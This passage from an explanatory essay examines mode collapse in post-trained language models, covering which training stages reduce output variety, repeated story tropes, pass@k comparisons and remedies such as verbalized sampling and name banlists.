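Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. To separate these from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the correct replies alone. The table gives the average distances for the base model and the finished Think model. The last column is the fall among correct replies divided by the fall among all replies.

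| Task | All replies | Correct replies | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

The paper's text gives lower shares: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the distances, which imply 65% for Think and 62% for Instruct. Removed errors account for the other 38% in Instruct, so the text may have swapped the two shares. On HumanEval, the paper puts real narrowing below 10%, and the Instruct distances give about the same result. The base model solved few of those problems, so most of its variety there came from failed programs.

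These shares are rough. The distance between correct replies can be measured only on prompts where at least two of the 16 replies are correct. The base model has fewer such prompts, and they are probably easier, so the two models' averages cover different problems.

Real narrowing doesn't always hurt the user either. Someone who wants the answer to a school mathematics problem gains little from a second correct solution. Users have most reason to want variety in stories and in answers to questions about values, but these tasks have no answer key, so the study can't separate bad replies from good alternatives. On PRISM, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety.

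### Why studies blame different stages

Older studies mostly attributed the loss of variety to reward-based training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF produced less varied output than SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, variety fell both among replies to a single prompt and across prompts. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Laura O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024), which is about mode collapse despite its title, measured each stage of a controlled training pipeline. It reported that SFT and reward-based training affected the variety of next tokens and the variety of finished outputs in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward step.

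Newer work often attributes the loss of variety to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report that Max Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop in story writing during DPO. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a similar result by Liu, in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, Xingyu Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of variety in reasoning to SFT.

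The Olmo 3 results on TruthfulQA show how both sides could be right. On the Instruct route, the model lost 8% of the base model's variety at SFT and 48% at DPO, much as Liu described. On the Think route, it lost 66% at SFT and 13% at DPO. The questions, the base model and the order of the stages were the same. Which stage a researcher blamed would have depended on which route's models they had.

Think also had only 38 points of variety left after SFT, so DPO had less to remove. This explains some of the difference at DPO but not all of it, because DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect on a model that has already narrowed because the model distinguishes little between the preferred and rejected replies. The two routes also used different preference pairs, and the study doesn't separate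 these explanations.

Averages over tasks also hide differences between them. Instruct lost more variety at SFT than at DPO on 9 of the 15 tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues summarize the results as Think collapsing at SFT and Instruct at DPO. For stories, Instruct lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO, so neither Olmo 3 route matches what Peeperkorn and colleagues found for story writing. On GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21 points, and verifiable-reward training then reduced it by 37.

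Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, which shows what RLHF adds but not how much variety the model had already lost before that stage. Next-token measures can also miss changes in whole replies, as the dispute over the wedding stories showed.

These findings show that SFT on narrow examples, DPO and verifiable-reward training can each reduce the variety of a model's outputs, so no single stage is responsible. How much each one reduces it depends on the data, the task and how much variety the earlier stages left.

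### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories offer an unusually clear case of models settling on one answer rather than another. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five plain requests such as "Write a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and an OLMo reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

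Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. These were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. They compared the stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

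| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction in pre-training | Stories in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, but still far rarer than in the models' output. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053, or about 4%, included at least one of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the other stories were very different, and included fan fiction, crude humour and adult content.

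Hamilton and Mimno counted words but did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. They concluded that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain how often models use them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they describe this as tracing the pattern to its source documents. The number 3,053 also overstates how many training stories resemble the lighthouse tale, because it includes stories about a mayor or a baker.

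Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content may lead models to fall back on the safest stories. This could be part of the explanation, but for avoidance alone to make the 3,053 stories 88.3% of what remained, a model would have to ignore more than 99% of the others.

The type of request may matter more. About 59,000 of the training stories come from WildChat and datasets derived from it, where a user might have asked for fan fiction about a certain character. A model can learn to write such stories on request and still not produce them when asked only to "write a story". The relevant figure is therefore the share of lighthouse stories among replies to similarly plain requests, which could be much higher than 4%.

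Sharpening could then make a plot that is rare in the training data dominate the output, provided that every alternative is rarer. Suppose that one plot has a probability of 4% and 96 other plots have 1% each. Raising these probabilities to the power 4, as in the coffee joke example, and rescaling them to sum to 100% lifts the first plot to 73%. This calculation shows only that the effect is possible, since nobody has measured the exponent for these stories.

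Typicality bias in its simplest form does not easily explain the names. If raters' taste for the familiar were the whole explanation, models should choose ordinary names, because the bias favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. Elias is rare in the web text used to train base models, and Elara is almost absent. The bias could still have amplified the names if SFT had already made them common, because the reference model for preference training is usually the SFT model. It could also favour a familiar kind of story, such as a gentle tale about a lonely craftsman, without favouring the name.

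Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted reply in each pair, so checking the rejected replies too could help settle the question. If Elias appears equally often in both, the preference data would not have directly led DPO to make the name more common. If the name appears mostly in accepted replies, the preferences favoured it or something that appeared with it.

Even if removing the 3,053 stories got rid of the name Elias, the model might overuse another name. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models began to overuse others.

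## Which uses suffer when outputs are alike

The harm from mode collapse depends on whether someone needs one reply or several different ones. If a model keeps writing about Elias and his lighthouse, the repetition bothers only people who see many of its stories, such as a teacher whose whole class used the same chatbot.

### One reply or a set

For a person who needs one reply, only the average quality of the model's replies matters. The usefulness of a set of replies also depends on how much they differ, because a second copy of a joke adds nothing. Training can therefore improve single replies while making sets of replies less useful.

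Suppose readers give joke A 8 points out of 10 and the other four coffee jokes 5 points each. At the original probabilities, the average joke scores 6.2. If training raises joke A's probability to 0.85 and shrinks the others in proportion, the average rises to 7.55. But a party host who asks for a joke ten times would get, on average, about 4.0 different jokes from the original model and 2.2 from the trained one.

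Separate requests can also form a set without anyone planning it. If ten guests each ask the model once for a joke to bring to a party, their jokes are better on average, but the party hears about two different jokes instead of four. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this pattern in creative writing as a social dilemma, in which each user benefits while the range of writing narrows.

### Where one good answer is enough

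For many requests, variety has no value. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, a fix for a broken function or a polite letter to a landlord wants the model's best answer every time.

Reliability matters a great deal here. Suppose a job has ten steps, every step must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. The Olmo 3 base model solves 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the finished Think model solves 93%. If those were their success rates at each step, the base model would finish about 0.3% of such jobs and the Think model about 48%. Zhou (2026) similarly argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that when a model's most common answer to a problem is already correct, it is desirable for training to concentrate more probability on that answer.

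This defence even applies to some creative writing. The finished Olmo 3 models wrote far less varied stories than the base model, but a judge preferred their stories in about 97% of comparisons, so a parent who wants one bedtime story is better off with a finished model.

Today's models can therefore handle factual questions, routine code, summaries, editing and one-off pieces of writing well despite mode collapse. But when a model's usual answer is wrong, asking again produces the same mistake, and the agreement between the two replies can look like confirmation.

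### Writing and brainstorming

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with no help and others with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative and more enjoyable on average, and less creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories resembled each other more than the unassisted ones did.

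Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with the post-trained model InstructGPT. InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, but GPT-3 did not. Most of the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed. This comparison suggests that post-training was the cause. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

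Later research extends the pattern to groups and to heavy use, though much of it compares models with people rather than testing people who use models. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas, and a 2026 study in which language models' outputs varied less than basic web search results. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite findings that human writers' plots are seven to nine times as diverse as models' plots, and that the gap widens as the models write more.

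Heavy use makes repetition likely, as their own data on character names show. Without any method to prevent repetition, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. Picking each name at random from a list of about 14 would give the same rate. With a list that short, ten stories with one named character each would contain a repeated name about 99% of the time.

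West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested originality by holding poetry contests. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two post-trained versions, Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, including coffee and sleep. In separate contests, people compared pairs of poems and picked the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred.

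| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

People's preferences among poems had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference optimization trains on choices like these, so it would tend to favour pleasantness but not originality.

The base model's poems were typically the least popular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, but one of them won a preference contest. An editor who reads dozens of poems and keeps the best might choose the base model, while a reader who wants one poem would choose a post-trained model. Four topics and 60 poems are too few to estimate how often the base model would win.

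### Choices that should be unpredictable

West and Potts also tested tasks that a model fails by being predictable. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came closest to an even spread. All the post-trained versions favoured 7, as people do, and Llama Instruct answered 7 most of the time.

Asking for ten numbers in a single reply made the overall distribution more even. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions then came closer to an even spread than the base model did. However, the post-trained models most often gave a list with no repeats, which looks varied but would occur in only about one in 650 truly random lists. Each number therefore helped to predict the next.

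This predictability made the models lose more often in the games, which were rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. Each model's opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The share of rounds a model lost was therefore roughly the average probability of that move.

| Model (70 billion parameters) | Rock paper scissors: rounds lost | Hide-and-seek: rounds lost |
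|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33% | 14% |
| Base model | 49% | 25% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 48% | 47% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 55% | 65% |
| Tülu 3, all stages | 56% | 67% |
| Llama Instruct | 67% | 69% |

(The base model also won more rounds of rock paper scissors than Tülu 3 after SFT, so it had the better overall result.)

A real opponent would have to infer the model's habits from past rounds, so the table shows a worst case. West and Potts also acknowledge that software can draw random numbers for a model. They think unpredictability matters more for an agent that bargains on a user's behalf, since a seller who can predict the agent's next offer has an advantage. They add that losing the ability to be unpredictable could be good for safety, because such agents often work in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

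### Repeated attempts at hard problems

A programmer can have a model write the same function 16 times, run tests on each version and keep one that passes. Pass@k is the standard measure of this use. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over all its problems. Researchers estimate it by collecting n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

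1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@k stays at 50% however many attempts it makes. A second model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so its pass@k is 20% at k = 1, 59% at k = 4 and 97% at k = 16. The first model is far better for someone who asks only once, but the second is better for someone who can make four or more attempts and check the answers. Without a way to check, a user who made 16 attempts with the second model would have about three correct answers mixed in with thirteen wrong ones.

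On GSM8K, the gap between Olmo 3's base and Think models is large when each gets one attempt per problem, but it almost disappears with 16 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues report that every model they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems with 16 attempts.

On harder problems, the base model can overtake the trained one. In 2025 this finding started a dispute about what verifiable-reward training (RLVR) teaches a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points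 at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as a measure of a model's reasoning boundary, the range of problems it can solve at all. They concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but also makes them lose some others. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only a little of the loss.

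#### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. They used a smaller language model to check each solution several times. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. On two easier benchmarks the difference was less clear, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

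Guessing can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. It produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes were not lucky guesses.

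#### Gains hidden by losses

A fall in total pass@k could also hide new abilities if the model learns to solve some problems but loses the ability to solve a larger number. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table compares the base model with a version trained with GRPO.

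| Pass@k | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, trained | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, trained | 10.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The base model takes the lead by k = 8 on MATH-500 and by k = 16 on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the final gap of 6.6 points on it is a difference of two problems.

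Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can hardly improve those odds, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In a similar run, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

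The argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, which still leaves room to improve.

Their experiments support the main idea. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on two harder benchmarks above the base model's level. The model could learn from a group of eight failures because wrong answers received a negative reward. Training on problems with higher success rates produced larger declines in pass@256. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

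If a trained model solves a problem once and its base model never did, that isn't clear evidence of a new ability. A base model with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The evidence is stronger when the base model fails on a whole class of problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. If the original model's success rate had been even one in 1,000, it would have been extremely unlikely to fail every attempt.

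*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller success in training a model that reads images as well as text to solve mazes. On the harder mazes, the base model found no valid route in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

#### Which problems the model loses

Zhou explains why training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model could solve. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 256 attempts will include a correct solution 92% of the time. But a training group of eight attempts will contain no solution 92% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the correct method. Training on easier problems also changes the same network and makes its output less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it enough. In three training runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen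 model, Zhou found that ordinary GRPO caused this kind of loss.

These findings show that RLVR can sometimes take a model beyond its base, but they also suggest that common recipes for mathematics tend to lose more problems than they gain at large k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found such a net loss across a range of benchmarks, even though accuracy on single attempts improved. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved but describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

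Whether the trained model or the base model is more useful depends on how many attempts a user can generate and check. The trained models in these studies did better with one or a few attempts, but the base model often solved more problems with dozens or hundreds. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the trained one could be different for the largest commercial models.

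### Training data written by models

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and near-copies are a poor use of the training budget. If a developer trained a model on Hamilton and Mimno's 5,000 Claude stories, about 2,800 of them would have the same title. Removing the duplicates would improve the set's balance but not add the kinds of stories it lacks.

Mode collapse also means that developers need more requests to get rare examples. Joke E originally had a probability of 0.08, so a developer needed 12.5 requests on average to get it once. If training raises joke A's probability to 0.85 and shrinks the others in proportion, joke E's falls to 0.02, and getting it once takes 50 requests on average.

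Model-written data can still be very useful. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k they tested. Unlike RLVR, this training added solutions from outside the model, and they concluded that it could expand the range of problems the model solves.

This result is compatible with the finding that Olmo 3 lost most of its variety after training on reasoning from two teacher models, because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to solve more problems while using fewer methods for each one.

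Mode collapse should do more damage when developers ask a model to invent mathematics problems, or to write stories from one plain request, than when they collect thousands of different problems and ask it to solve them. The collected problems already make the data varied, whereas the model has to supply the variety in invented problems and stories. Yue and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this prediction, because they did not vary how diverse the teacher's solutions were.

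### Standing in for many people

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents or customers. These models should reproduce the distribution of people's answers, including the unpopular ones. Most of the small models that Skobelev and colleagues tested on opinion surveys gave less varied answers than real people did.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, checked whether nine open models agree with each other. They described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 US airports, and asked each model to write down a probability for each destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times, and also tested the models on restaurants and consumer products.

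Each model was fairly consistent, and its favourite destinations settled after a few repetitions, but different models had different favourites. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes. Changing details of the prompt, such as the simulated traveller's background or the season, produced smaller divergences, from 0.13 to 0.33.

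The study didn't compare the answers with those of real travellers, so it can't show which model was most accurate. It does show that stable answers are weak evidence of accuracy, since several models can each give stable answers and still disagree. Models that word their replies similarly, as in the time metaphors, may still make different predictions about people.

Earlier comparisons with real people had mixed results. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and others found that a model's answers correlated with those of human subgroups when the prompts described people's backgrounds. Another 2023 study, by Shibani Santurkar and others, found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of US demographic groups, even when the prompt asked for a particular group's views. Both studies used old models, but together with the newer results, they give little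 reason to trust simulated respondents without checking them against real ones.

People who ask about contested values usually want help thinking rather than a random stranger's opinion, so the harm from similar replies depends on their content. The Olmo 3 Think model's large loss of variety on the PRISM prompts could be harmless if each reply explained the main positions fairly, since every user would see several views. It would be much worse if each reply defended the same position, because everyone would get the same one-sided advice.

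Karouzos and colleagues used an inference classifier to compare replies to the same PRISM prompt, which gives some evidence about whether the replies took different positions. The Think model's replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, but the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Instruct result as a narrowing of both wording and position. The scores don't show whether the shared position was a balanced summary or one side of the argument, so someone would have to read the replies to find out.

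## How much variety can be recovered, and at what cost

A user who keeps getting the same lighthouse story can change the prompt. Someone who runs the model can also change how the software picks tokens, and a developer can train the model differently. These remedies take very different amounts of effort, and the easier ones work only if the model still gives the missing replies a usable probability.

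### Sampling settings

Raising the temperature requires no extra training or computation, and it helps as long as sensible alternatives aren't too rare. But a high temperature also raises the probability of the huge number of tokens that make no sense at a given point.

Suppose a trained model gives its favourite next token a probability of 0.99 and one sensible alternative 0.001, while 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.009 equally. Sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The square root raises the alternative's value from 0.001 to 0.032, but it raises the unsuitable tokens' combined value from 0.009 to 30. After rescaling, the unsuitable tokens have 97% of the probability, and the alternative is back at 0.001.

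Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this. With the cut-off at a tenth of the top token's probability, as in Jiang and colleagues' test, it would remove all the unsuitable tokens in this example. It would also remove the alternative, which is only about a thirtieth as probable as the top token at T = 2. A cut-off of one fiftieth would keep the alternative, which would then appear about 3% of the time, but it would also allow more mistakes elsewhere in the text. Min-p also requires the token probabilities, which users of closed models usually don't have.

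In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained their own models and sampled stories from them at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. For the models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raising the temperature lowered the quality of the stories, and beyond a certain point it stopped making them more varied.

### Asking for several answers at once

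Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put an instruction before the user's request to write five possible responses, give each a numeric probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. A user who asks for a coffee joke then gets five jokes, each with a probability. A person or a program can keep all five or pick one, at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. To collect 30 jokes, a program sends the same prompt six times. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and lower thresholds produce more varied replies.

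The method works because different prompts have different most-likely replies. If a user asks for one joke, the most likely reply is the most typical joke, but a list that repeats that joke five times would be an unlikely reply to a request for five, so the model has to include less typical ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for each answer's probability leads the model to imitate the spread of answers in its pre-training text.

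They checked this argument by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pre-training text. When asked for one state at a time, the model mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. States are an easy case because their names, unlike the kinds of coffee joke, can be counted in a text collection.

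In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased the average embedding distance between replies by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with ordinary prompting. When the model was asked for a story opening with the words "Without a goodbye", three published examples from ordinary prompting all began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. The examples from verbalized sampling were about an email from a departing friend, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

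Zhang and colleagues also followed the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through its training. The base model's poems had an average distance of 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the distance fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30%. After DPO, ordinary prompting kept 23.8% of the base model's variety and verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Verbalized sampling thus recovered a little over half of the variety lost with ordinary prompting.

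A separate test supports the gain in variety. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared verbalized sampling with their own training method, so they had no reason to favor verbalized sampling. Two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote 30 responses to each of 200 prompts, 100 from each of two collections. With verbalized sampling, the average distance was 1.4 to 1.9 times that of ordinary sampling. Quality scores from language-model judges also rose in all four comparisons.

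Zhang and colleagues found, however, that asking for a list of replies, with or without probabilities, lowered the average quality, though less in larger models than in smaller ones. In the larger models, two more elaborate versions improved quality instead. One had the model reason step by step before writing the list, and the other asked for more replies over several turns. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Very long lists made the replies worse, which is why the standard prompt asks for only five.

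Average distance can also exaggerate how much a group of users would benefit. Suppose every request returns the same five coffee jokes. Among the 30 jokes from six requests, about 17% of pairs would match. If a model instead told one joke per request and chose joke A 85% of the time, about 73% of pairs would match. The average distance would be roughly three times as high with the lists, yet every user would receive the same list. This is an extreme case, but the method doesn't account for what other users have received.

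### What the stated probabilities add

Much of the benefit might come from asking for several replies, and the probabilities might add little. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how different the two replies in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For each task, 30 people rated 90 pairs.

| Task | One reply at a time | List of replies | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
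| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list accounts for more than 90% of the improvement for jokes, about a third for poems, and almost none for stories.

Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking a model for probabilities. They usually prompt a model to list all the answers it can think of. They tried adding a request for probabilities to that prompt, and also putting the request into a system prompt in the style of verbalized sampling. They measured diversity coverage, which counts distinct answers and weights them by quality. The table gives coverage after 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions. A score of 100% would require 200 different answers of the highest quality.

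| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| System prompt: all answers | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| System prompt: all answers, with probabilities | 9.1% | 7.3% |

On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, the probabilities sometimes helped. With the system prompt, they raised Llama's coverage after 50 answers from 72% to 79%, but with the plain request, they lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 84%.

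These results don't refute the ratings for poems and stories, because Liu and colleagues tested only two models, asked for all possible answers rather than five, and used a measure that includes quality. Together, the two studies provide good evidence for asking for several answers but weaker evidence for asking for their probabilities, so someone who wants ten party jokes can just ask for ten different ones.

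Listing has a drawback too. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt in three ways, picking a model at random for each prompt.

| Answers requested at a time | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

The number of distinct answers doubled, but average quality fell by about a quarter. Quality also fell over the course of a list and became less predictable. On another set of questions, the answers in long lists were about a third as long as answers given one at a time. Asking for a single answer is therefore still better when a user needs only one good reply.

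### Varied practice problems

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra variety makes synthetic training data more useful. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each generate 1,000 competition mathematics questions with several prompting methods, and a third model wrote the solutions. They fine-tuned three small models on each set and averaged the models' scores on three mathematics tests.

| Source of the questions | Average accuracy |
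|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.8% |
| One question at a time | 30.6% |
| Lists of five | 34.3% |
| Lists of five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Several rounds of lists with probabilities | 37.5% |

Small models trained on questions requested one at a time did slightly worse than those given no extra training, as one would expect when a collapsed model writes the problems. Training on questions requested in lists improved the small models, and in this case requesting probabilities as well improved them further. The prompting method could also have changed how hard or how well written the questions were, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

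### Choosing a model for each prompt

Different models have different strengths, so Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small program that uses a numerical representation of the prompt to predict which of 18 open models will give the best set of answers. This avoids having to run all 18 models and compare their answers.

The router reached a diversity coverage of 26.3% on new prompts of the same type, compared with 23.8% for always using the best overall model. Choosing the best model for every prompt would have reached 33.0%. The router picked the best model for only about 24% of prompts, but its other choices were often good enough. It made generation two to three times slower, mainly because it often picked models larger than the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had the best overall average.

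On a different set of questions, the same router did not significantly outperform the best single model, but a version with a more general representation of the prompt did (40.7% against 38.6%). A router trained on answers to one style of request also did poorly on other styles. Splitting the 50 answers between two models helped a little more, but in a small trial, using three or more gave no further benefit.

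The newest commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 24 to 27 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 43 for the small OLMo model. Their answers were much better, though, so their coverage was only slightly lower.

### Banning a stock answer

If a model overuses the name Elara, the obvious remedy is to forbid it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most common character names and told it not to use them. They then calculated how often two characters drawn at random from the model's stories shared a name, and how much of this overlap came from names that had been common before the ban and how much from other names.

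The old names' contribution to the chance of a match fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but other names' contribution rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 began to use the name Hemlock, which appeared 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. By their figures, the total chance of a match still fell by more than three quarters, from about 7.3% to 1.6%, so their claim that banlists merely displace repetition goes too far.

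The ban also made the names stranger. The share of English names that appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, and the share of German names found in a Berlin register fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters, became more repetitive overall, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times after receiving the list. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names produced no improvement.

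Training a model to avoid certain words can have the same side effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma that Samuel Paech and colleagues had fine-tuned to suppress overused phrases. The names it was trained to avoid became rare, but new favourites became more common.

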